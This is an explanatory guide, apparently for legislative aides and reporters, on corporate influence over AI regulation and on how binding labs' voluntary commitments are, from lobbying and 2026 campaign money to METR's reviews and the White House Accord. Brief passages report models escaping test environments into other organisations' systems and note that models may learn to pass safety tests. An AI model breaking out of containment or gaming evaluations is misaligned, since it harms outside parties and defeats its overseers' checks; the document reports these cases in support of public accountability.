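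Some of the mechanisms also have little to do with changing a rule. The study counts disregarding existing laws, for example. If a lab trains a model on books without permission, it may be breaking copyright law, but it hasn't persuaded anyone to weaken that law. Using this broad list, the readers found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, but they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency.

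Their most useful result for testing the complexity argument is their count of the reasons people gave for resisting rules, which appeared in 49 articles. The most common reason was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind other countries, came third, and appeals to competitiveness (12) came fourth. The argument that lawmakers misunderstand technology was infrequent. Opponents of regulation may speak differently in private. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed said that executives who oppose regulation often dismiss experts outside the industry as old and out of date.

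### Industry money in AI research

Officials who distrust a company's evidence can turn to universities, but many AI researchers there also depend on companies. Birhane and colleagues list grants, sponsored doctorates, and joint posts that let professors earn a company salary while publishing under a university's name. Researchers who study large models may also need a company's computing power, and to get it they may choose questions that interest the company. One expert told Wei and colleagues about asking a group of researchers at a conference on fairness in AI, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share of them had.

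A company can influence policy without changing anyone's mind by giving academics who already agree with it money, posts on advisory boards and time away from teaching. Each of them may do honest work, but officials will hear more from them than from equally good researchers without a sponsor. Checking individual papers for errors would not reveal this influence. An investigator would have to compare which questions get funded, or which academics get invited to testify, with and without company support.

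Birhane and colleagues cite research from other industries, including tobacco and chemicals, in which company funding shaped scientific conclusions. For AI, both they and Wei and colleagues mainly document financial ties and people's concerns about them. Better evidence would come from comparing how differently funded studies answer the same question, such as whether chatbots give women worse medical advice than men. The comparison should include companies' unpublished studies, since a company can also mislead by releasing only favourable results.

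Sponsorship does not always silence critics. Both of these papers on capture appeared at conferences that Birhane and colleagues list as sponsored by large technology companies. But nobody can count the papers that researchers decided not to write. An aide preparing a hearing could ask each academic witness who paid for the research, who supplied the data or computing power, and whether a company could have stopped publication.

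### Lobbying

The lobbying figures people quote usually count lobbyists, meetings or dollars. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023. Industry hired 85% of these lobbyists. In Brussels, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with industry. These figures show that companies had far more access than other groups, but they are three years old and do not show what the access achieved.

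For more recent American figures, a reporter can use the quarterly reports that lobbying firms and companies file with Congress. These list the subjects and often the bills a lobbyist worked on, but give only one total for each client. If a company spent $3 million on lobbying about tax, immigration and AI, outsiders cannot tell how much went on AI, so a headline saying it spent $3 million lobbying on AI would be wrong.

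Some spending aimed at lawmakers never appears in those reports. A trade association spent $25 million on advertisements about beneficial uses of AI, according to one of the experts interviewed in 2024. Birhane and colleagues describe a campaign in which Meta spent millions of dollars presenting data centres as good for farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico. Public statements can also mislead. According to Wei and colleagues, many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A records request for a company's letters to an agency can reveal the difference.

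### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the November 2026 US congressional elections, mostly through super PACs. These are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or attack candidates, as long as they don't coordinate with a campaign. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money was spent before November, as *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) also notes.

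Two networks led the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

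A frontier lab or its executives helped to fund each side of what reporters often describe as a contest between the industry and the safety camp. Even if Public First wants rules that most voters would welcome, its spending shouldn't count as the public having a say, because voters did not choose its aims and can't remove its leaders.

The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge, using federal election records, gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, more than two-fifths of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all primaries.

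Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat Bores, and he lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. If Lasher votes for the safeguards that Bores would have supported, the spending will not have changed that vote. It may still have made other legislators less willing to sponsor AI bills, because they saw the network target someone who had written an AI law. A researcher could test this by checking whether legislators with less secure seats stopped sponsoring such bills after the primary more often than legislators whose seats were too safe for the money to matter.

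The industry did poorly in the general election. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for a Senate seat in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". It was the most that AI super PACs spent on any competitive race that month. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

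The national swing complicates this result. Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost. Since the losers included candidates backed by each network, their party probably explains their defeats better than their views on AI do. The networks also avoided most close contests. By late October, they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, according to Sledge.

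A group can also make itself look powerful by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI networks modelled themselves, advertised a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated its races by how close they were. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to supporting candidates who lost. An earlier tally, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), combines both industries and shows that their side lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. Neither tally measures the AI groups alone, since the first covers Fairshake and cryptocurrency supplied most of the $250 million in the second.

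A reporter should therefore look only at competitive races, and record separately how much money went to each side, what each candidate had said about AI, and how each candidate's party did in similar districts without AI money. Even a clear effect on elections would not show that the money changed a rule, because a new member of Congress can do that only by voting, amending or bargaining.

### Opinion polls and what governments adopted

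An investigator also has to know what the public wanted to show that money displaced its wishes. Birhane and colleagues cite three surveys as evidence of broad support for regulating AI. In one, with 2,000 responses, 68% named threats to privacy and civil rights as a concern. In the second, by Pew Research in 2023, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI. In the third, 72% of British respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI.

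Only the British result is about regulation. A patient may dislike the idea of a doctor relying on AI but want the hospital to handle it without a new law. But a legislator can't learn from the British result how strict the rules should be, or whether respondents would still want rules that delayed a useful medicine.

Questions about pausing AI need the same care. One pollster could ask whether labs should stop building more powerful models until someone shows the models are safe. Another could ask whether American labs should stop while Chinese labs continue. Someone could reasonably say yes to the first and no to the second, yet a newspaper could report either result as support for "a pause". Anyone comparing a poll with a law should print the full question, the answers on offer, the date and who paid for the poll, and then check that the law deals with the same question.

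Meanwhile, Britain has delayed its AI bill, the US president has signed an order aimed at stopping states from regulating AI, and the European Commission has moved to "simplify" the AI Act before it applies in full. The British case allows the closest comparison, because the 72% and the delayed bill come from the same country. But it doesn't show that companies overrode the public. A news report that Birhane and colleagues cite attributes the delay to a wish to stay in line with the Trump administration, which would make another government the immediate cause. Voters who favour a law may also care more about hospitals or rents, so ministers can postpone it without losing much support.

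Americans decided some questions about data centres directly. Stan reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the midterms. These results are firmer evidence than a poll because the votes were real and the question was specific. But the measures were held in places where somebody had cared enough to organise one, and people may have voted against a data centre because of electricity bills or noise. Congress can't learn from these results how voters want labs to test their models.

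### Showing that money or access changed a rule

The best evidence of influence concerns a particular passage in a particular rule. An aide or reporter could take these steps:

1. Choose one provision, such as the deadline for reporting incidents, and collect every dated version of it, including drafts released through records requests.
2. Find out who asked for each change and when. If the new wording appeared before a company asked for it, that request did not cause the change.
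3. List everyone else who wanted the same change, and any other events that could explain it, such as a court ruling, a budget cut or an election.
4. Ask the officials for their reasons, and compare the answers with what they wrote at the time.
5. Look for a comparison, such as a similar bill that companies ignored, or requests from other groups about the same bill.
6. Only then judge the result against a standard for the public interest written down at the start.

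For the incident deadline, the investigator might find an email in which a committee lawyer writes that fifteen days is "what the lab can live with". That would be strong evidence that the lab influenced the deadline. But if hospitals had asked a month earlier for fifteen days, because three days was too short to find out what had gone wrong, the lab's meeting may have made no difference.

Comparisons between places need care because companies choose where to lobby. They have little reason to spend money against a bill that is sure to fail, so they concentrate on bills with a real chance. A researcher might therefore find that heavily lobbied bills pass more often, and wrongly conclude that lobbying against a bill helps it. Researchers should compare bills that had similar prospects before the lobbying began.

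Counting successful requests also requires sorting them by importance. In this invented example, officials receive 70 requests to change a draft.

| Requests accepted | Companies | Civil society groups |
|---|---|---|
| Minor changes | 11 of 25 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Major changes | 1 of 15 (7%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |
| All changes | 12 of 40 (30%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |

Overall, companies succeed three times as often. Most of that gap arises because a larger share of their requests are for minor changes, such as corrections to a definition, which officials readily accept from anyone. Among requests of similar importance, the two groups succeed about equally often. But the one major change the companies won could matter more than the other 14 accepted requests combined, so the investigator has to read it.

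The table also starts too late to show who shaped the first draft. If the companies had already persuaded officials to leave out independent testing, they would have no reason to ask for its removal, and their most important success would not appear among the 12. The investigator would need outlines and meeting notes from before the draft, and would have to ask officials which options they considered and dropped.

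## Judging company ethics and voluntary commitments

Labs try to influence government rules and also write their own. Company-led governance means rules that a company or industry body writes, applies and can change itself. A lab may argue that such rules make legislation unnecessary, so an aide or reporter has to judge how much the rules bind the lab, and five questions can help them do that.

1. Is the commitment specific? Two honest readers should be able to agree on whether the company has kept it.
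2. Who checks it? Find out who chooses and pays the checkers, and what they get to see.
3. Who can change it? A company that can rewrite a promise before breaking it will never be in breach.
4. What happens on breach? The answer may be a fine, a lost contract, bad publicity or nothing.
5. Could an outsider tell? Someone with no access to the company should be able to find out whether it kept its word.

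Suppose the company whose chatbot discusses dieting with teenagers announces that it "takes young people's wellbeing seriously". Nothing it does could clearly break that promise. Now suppose it promises that from 1 March the chatbot will give no calorie targets to users under 18. It also promises that a children's hospital will run 500 test conversations every three months and publish the number of failures, and that if there are more than five, the company will switch off diet advice for those users. This promise does well on four of the questions. It does badly on the question of who can change it, because the company can end the hospital's contract in April.

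The mother who objected to the chatbot's advice still had no part in any of this. Perhaps she was worried about the chatbot praising skipped meals, which the promise doesn't cover. An investigator therefore also has to ask whether the public could influence the commitment at any point from the first draft to the latest revision.

### Google's ethics council, Timnit Gebru and the Partnership on AI

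In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI, with four meetings planned that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before the first meeting. The council would have been weak even if it had survived, since Google chose the members and had no duty to follow their advice. The episode shows that pressure can change a company's plans, but much of it came from employees, who have leverage over their employer that the public lacks.

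A company can also employ its own critics. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020. Managers had told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names from it. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said the paper ignored relevant research and fell below the company's standard for publication.

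Outsiders had no rule to judge that decision by, because Google had not published the grounds on which managers could stop a paper. Reuters reported the same month that Google had added a review of papers on "sensitive topics" and had asked authors in at least three cases not to show its technology in a negative light. The public learned of the dispute because Gebru and her colleagues spoke out, but had no way to influence the outcome.

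The Partnership on AI brings companies together with universities and charities. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016. It publishes guidance on good practice and has opened some of it to public comment, but members face no penalty for ignoring the guidance. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes. That is one member's judgement, but the companies could have answered it by naming a product they had changed on the partnership's advice.

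### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, for example, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numerical values that make up a model) from theft, and to help users recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The White House consulted 20 other governments about the text but did not ask for public comment.

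The commitments included no penalties and set up no inspector. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and applied it to what the 16 companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

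A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its commitment, but the company may still guard its models well. It has a good reason not to publish details of its defences, since thieves could use them. But it could hire a security firm to inspect them and publish only the firm's conclusion. The study is therefore a better measure of how much outsiders can find out than of compliance, and a reporter shouldn't write that 11 companies broke their promise.

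### Ethics washing and what would refute it

Critics often accuse companies of ethics washing, which means displaying ethical commitments that do not constrain what they do. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a well-known version of this charge in 2019, after serving on the 52-member expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI. He complained that the group had softened its "red lines", such as a ban on autonomous weapons, and argued that industry encourages ethical debate to delay legislation.

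The charge can be true even if everyone involved is sincere, because a company's ethics staff may believe in a policy that never changes a decision. To refute the charge, the company has to point to a decision in which it gave something up and which it would have made differently without the commitment. If a critic dismisses every such example as publicity, no evidence can refute the charge, and it would apply equally to any company.

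Google's pledge on weapons shows how hard it can be to tell whether a voluntary commitment constrains a company. In June 2018 Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit those principles. Google also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so withdrawing may have cost it less than the contract's size suggests. In February 2025 Google deleted the pledge. The pledge may well have constrained Google for a time, but anyone who had relied on it had no say in its removal.

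More recent examples also count against the charge. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which their models misbehaved. Slower training is expensive for companies in a race. But these are the companies' own accounts, and they might have slowed down because of the incidents even if they had promised nothing beforehand.

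### Who rewrites the labs' safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a lab's own policy on catastrophic risks. It lists dangerous abilities to test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the lab will add when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one.

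These frameworks are much more specific than most ethical principles, and they have had visible effects. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, although it had not established that the model had reached the threshold for them. But each lab can revise its own framework without outside approval, usually by a decision of its executives and board.

Companies have both loosened and tightened their voluntary safety commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers its framework covers. Anthropic's original policy had promised to pause training if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause unilaterally,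 arguing that this would achieve little while competitors carried on. It also began publishing regular risk reports.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists further changes to the policy since the previous report. The company updated its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that automates AI research, along with its rules on redaction and on how people review the reports. An updated threshold may be stricter or looser, so an aide should compare the old and new wording and ask whether any model was close to the old threshold. A lab that raises a threshold shortly before a model would have crossed it can truthfully say that it complied.

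The public has no formal role in these revisions. A citizen can email a lab, but the lab does not have to reply or publish the email.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let METR, an outside non-profit that tests how capable and dangerous AI models are, review its risk reports. The arrangement began with a trial in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from the company's models acting on their own to be "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report. METR (2026) later reviewed part of the February 2026 report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards, which suggests that an outside reviewer can affect what a lab publishes.

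The 186-page August report argued that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

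An outsider who read the public report carefully would have thought the monitoring was better than it was. Only a reviewer with access to the private version could correct that impression.

The terms of the review matter as much as its findings. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such criticism. But a veto makes a set of published reviews hard to interpret, because if a lab suppressed the four most critical of ten reviews, the public would see only the six more favorable ones.

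Anthropic has since changed the terms. In October 2026 it gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and it could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The company kept the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That motive is reasonable, since publishing the details might speed up the race. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, so readers at least know that they are taking METR's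 word for those conclusions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had written the threshold and also decided whether a model had reached it. METR could disagree publicly but could not make the company act.

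Gyges (2026) thinks that is fatal, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. Gyges also quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and adds that the law would probably disqualify accountants in that position. METR's willingness to publish awkward findings is some evidence against the worry about social ties. It doesn't answer the point about authority, because METR, unlike a government inspector, can return after a hostile report only if the company agrees.

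More access would not solve everything. Cotra points out that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a model may have learned in training to do well on the tests. An auditor can therefore confirm that a lab ran the tests it promised, but has much less evidence for judging whether the model is safe.

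The public had no part in choosing what METR examined. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the August report covers catastrophic risks from misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and that it does not claim to be exhaustive. However good the reviewers are, someone who fears losing a job to AI won't find that risk assessed in the report.

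### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which later announcements include under SpaceX. The document takes up two pages, one of them for signatures, and asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

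- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other computer systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves open the possibility that governments will one day turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026)). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called it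 a start, and said the aim was to give Americans confidence that the technology works as intended (The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026)).

The original text had no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and will have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on boards is softer. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

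These dates make part of the accord easy to check. On 1 January a reporter can ask all six companies who their auditor is, and a company that can't name one has missed the deadline. But the accord sets no date for finishing the audits. Each company hires its own auditor, and under the four layers the auditor's findings go to the board, with no mention of the public. The minimum standards are internal too, so a company could meet the January deadline with very low ones. The reporter should also ask what the contract covers, whether the auditor may publish its conclusions, and whether the company can dismiss it for an unwelcome report.

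The public could not comment on the accord before it was signed, or on the dates afterwards. Sometimes people can't read the rules at all. In August 2026, the White House met the leading developers to settle how it would deal with frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House did not share the rulebook, which annoyed smaller labs. A commitment that only its parties have read fails the question about outsiders.

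Voluntary pledges have multiplied since. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, a French initiative that includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. In early December several of the same companies signed the ten Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit focused on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted them after King Charles III invited interested parties to a meeting in Scotland, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Anthropic and OpenAI thus signed three pledges in about ten weeks. A legislative aide should check whether the newest one contains anything the company had not already promised, since repeating a promise adds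 nothing unless the new version provides for someone to check compliance or a penalty for breaking it.

### The planned standards body and FINRA

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a permanent body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and OpenAI has confirmed that the three companies are working on it (Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)).

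The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, fines them, and can bar people from the business. It is an example of co-regulation, in which an industry body writes or applies rules under a public authority's supervision. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment and must approve most of them. The SEC also inspects FINRA and hears appeals against FINRA's penalties. Investors can therefore object to a proposed rule with the SEC before the rule takes effect.

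SAFA would copy the private part of this arrangement. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but the plan does not yet specify any enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Without a law like the one behind FINRA, a lab that disliked SAFA's rules could leave.

The labs first wanted government supervision. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input in July. 李's Chinese summary of The Information's story, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards within the industry before the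 government did more. Other companies and the government were therefore partly responsible for the lack of oversight, so it would be wrong to present SAFA simply as a scheme by its founders to avoid supervision.

Several decisions are still open, and some could favour the founders. The working group has not settled who may join or whether SAFA will run tests itself. The group does not expect SAFA to cover Meta or most developers of open-weight models at first, but SAFA could cover them once their models pass a threshold that it would set. Some people in the industry fear this would let three companies write entry rules for their competitors. The group's list of possible scientific advisers includes Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive and one of the three reviewers of Anthropic's August report, though the group may not have approached everyone on the list. If Barnes took such a post, she would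 be advising a body that certifies auditors and was founded by a company METR audits.

Some critics of the plan accept industry bodies. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, draws the lesson from finance that they can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. In July, before the government's plan stalled, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the success of a FINRA-style regulator would depend on design choices then being made. A citizens' group that wants influence over SAFA would do best to act before the founders adopt a charter. It could ask them to publish draft standards for comment, answer the comments in writing and publish the results of audits.

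### The results in one table

The entries for SAFA describe a plan and could change before the launch.

| Commitment | Specific? | Who checks it | Who can change it | On breach | Could an outsider tell? | Public influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ethics council, 2019 | Only the number of meetings | Nobody | Google | Nothing | Yes, that Google ended it | None; mainly staff protest |
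| Google's in-house ethics research, 2020 | No published grounds for stopping a paper | Google's managers | Google | Nothing | Only because researchers spoke out | None |
| Partnership on AI | Partly, in its guidance | Nobody routinely | The partnership | No penalty | Seldom | Comments on some guidance |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Some of the eight | Academics, from public material | The companies | No penalty in the text | Partly; hardly at all on security | None on the text |
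| Frontier safety frameworks | Mostly | The lab, sometimes with outside reviewers | The lab | Bad publicity; a fine where law requires compliance | Partly | None on the labs' texts |
| Anthropic's reviews by METR | Yes, on access and redaction | METR | Anthropic | METR can object publicly | Partly; much of the evidence is secret | None |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Dates yes, standards no | Auditors whom the companies hire | The companies and the White House | Nothing | Whether they hired auditors, not what the auditors found | None |
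| SAFA (planned) | Not yet | Certified auditors, possibly SAFA too | The three founders | Undecided | Undecided | None so far |

Adding up the good answers in a row would be misleading because one bad answer can cancel the rest. A precise promise with an honest checker does little good if the company can withdraw it just before keeping it would hurt the company. Newer commitments are generally more specific than older ones and more often involve an outside checker, but the last column has barely changed. Labs have included expert reviewers much faster than the people those experts are meant to protect.

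### The case for company-led governance

Companies can act faster than governments. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its rules for general-purpose models did not begin to apply until August 2025. Anthropic gave six outside reviewers access to its systems about a month after Amodei publicly promised to. Because AI changes within months, an imperfect safeguard now may prevent more harm than a better one in four years.

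AI companies also learn of some dangers first. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. The accord's clause on models that break into other systems followed those disclosures. A legislature working without the companies' help might not have known to write it. But the public also depends on the companies to disclose the next incident.

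Flexibility is valuable while nobody knows how to measure some of the risks. If a law fixed today's best test for dangerous behaviour, labs might have to keep running it after their models had learned to pass it. A company can replace a test within a week, but the replacement could be easier to pass, so the argument for flexibility is strongest when the company has to publish each change and explain why it was made.

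Voluntary rules can also help where there is no law. Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models, and without the accord there would be no national promise to hire auditors. But if legislators treat the accord as a substitute for a law, it may delay one that would have done more. Trump's remark that companies should police themselves suggests that some officials see it that way. A reporter could test this for a particular bill by checking whether its opponents cite the accord as a reason to vote against it.

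Some voluntary commitments later became law. Labs had been publishing safety frameworks for two years when California adopted SB 53 in September 2025. The act requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Existing frameworks showed legislators that the requirement was workable and made it harder for the companies that had them to call the idea impossible. The public also had a chance to comment, which no lab had offered, when an expert group advising the governor invited responses to its draft report that spring. But the act lets each lab write its own framework, so California can't fine a lab for promising too little.

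## Finding who controls the decisions inside a lab

Even under California's act, people inside the lab make most of the decisions. To judge how much influence outsiders have over those people, an aide or reporter first has to identify them. Press releases seldom help, because they attribute every decision to "the company".

### Reading a control structure

Five kinds of decision matter most to the public:

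- Training: whether to build a more capable model, and how fast.
- Internal use: what a new model may do inside the lab before outsiders know it exists.
- Release: whether the model is safe enough to sell.
- Access: who may use it, and for what.
- Safety policy: whether to change the lab's own rules.

An investigator can ask four questions about each.

1. Who decides? Look for a named post or committee.
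2. Who can overrule that person or committee?
3. Who can remove them? Then ask who can remove the removers, and carry on until the chain ends.
4. What must the lab disclose, to whom and by when?

A lab's head of safety may be able to veto a release, but if the chief executive can dismiss the head of safety, the veto lasts only as long as the chief executive tolerates it. If the board can dismiss the chief executive, it also matters who elects the board. Tracing who can remove whom eventually leads to voters for a government minister, but for a company it usually leads to shareholders, and at some labs to people who choose their own successors.

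Safety frameworks often name who decides on a release. A lab's certificate of incorporation sets out who votes on what, and a company that sells shares to the public must also publish a prospectus. Decisions about training and internal use leave the fewest public records. California requires the largest developers to send state officials regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but the public can't read them.

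These documents show what people are allowed to do. It is harder to tell whether anyone would use a power against the wishes of staff and investors, as OpenAI found in 2023.

### OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board was entitled to do this because OpenAI was a charity that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and the investors, including Microsoft, had no vote on who ran it.

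After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days after the dismissal and that most of the directors who had removed him left. Staff and investors had overruled the board without any formal power to do so.

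An independent review found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. The crisis is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous release, even though people often retell it as a defeat for safety. However, the same employees could threaten to leave again in that situation.

The charity existed to ensure that AI benefits all of humanity. Nobody outside the company and its investors helped decide who would run it.

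### How attorneys general changed OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose. The charity that controlled the business would have received shares and spent the proceeds on good causes, but would have lost that control.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, both elected officials, could obstruct the plan. American states supervise the assets of charities, and OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and had its offices in California, so it needed to satisfy both. Campaigners could therefore petition these officials. A coalition of more than 60 Californian non-profits and foundations urged their attorney general to protect the charity's assets, and former OpenAI employees joined academics in an open letter against the plan. Elon Musk, a co-founder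 who now ran a competitor, was also suing.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. OpenAI abandoned its plan and gave a reason at the time, which is better evidence of outside influence than most lobbying cases offer. It doesn't show how much the campaigners contributed, since the attorneys general might have objected without them and Musk's lawsuit gave OpenAI another reason to back down.

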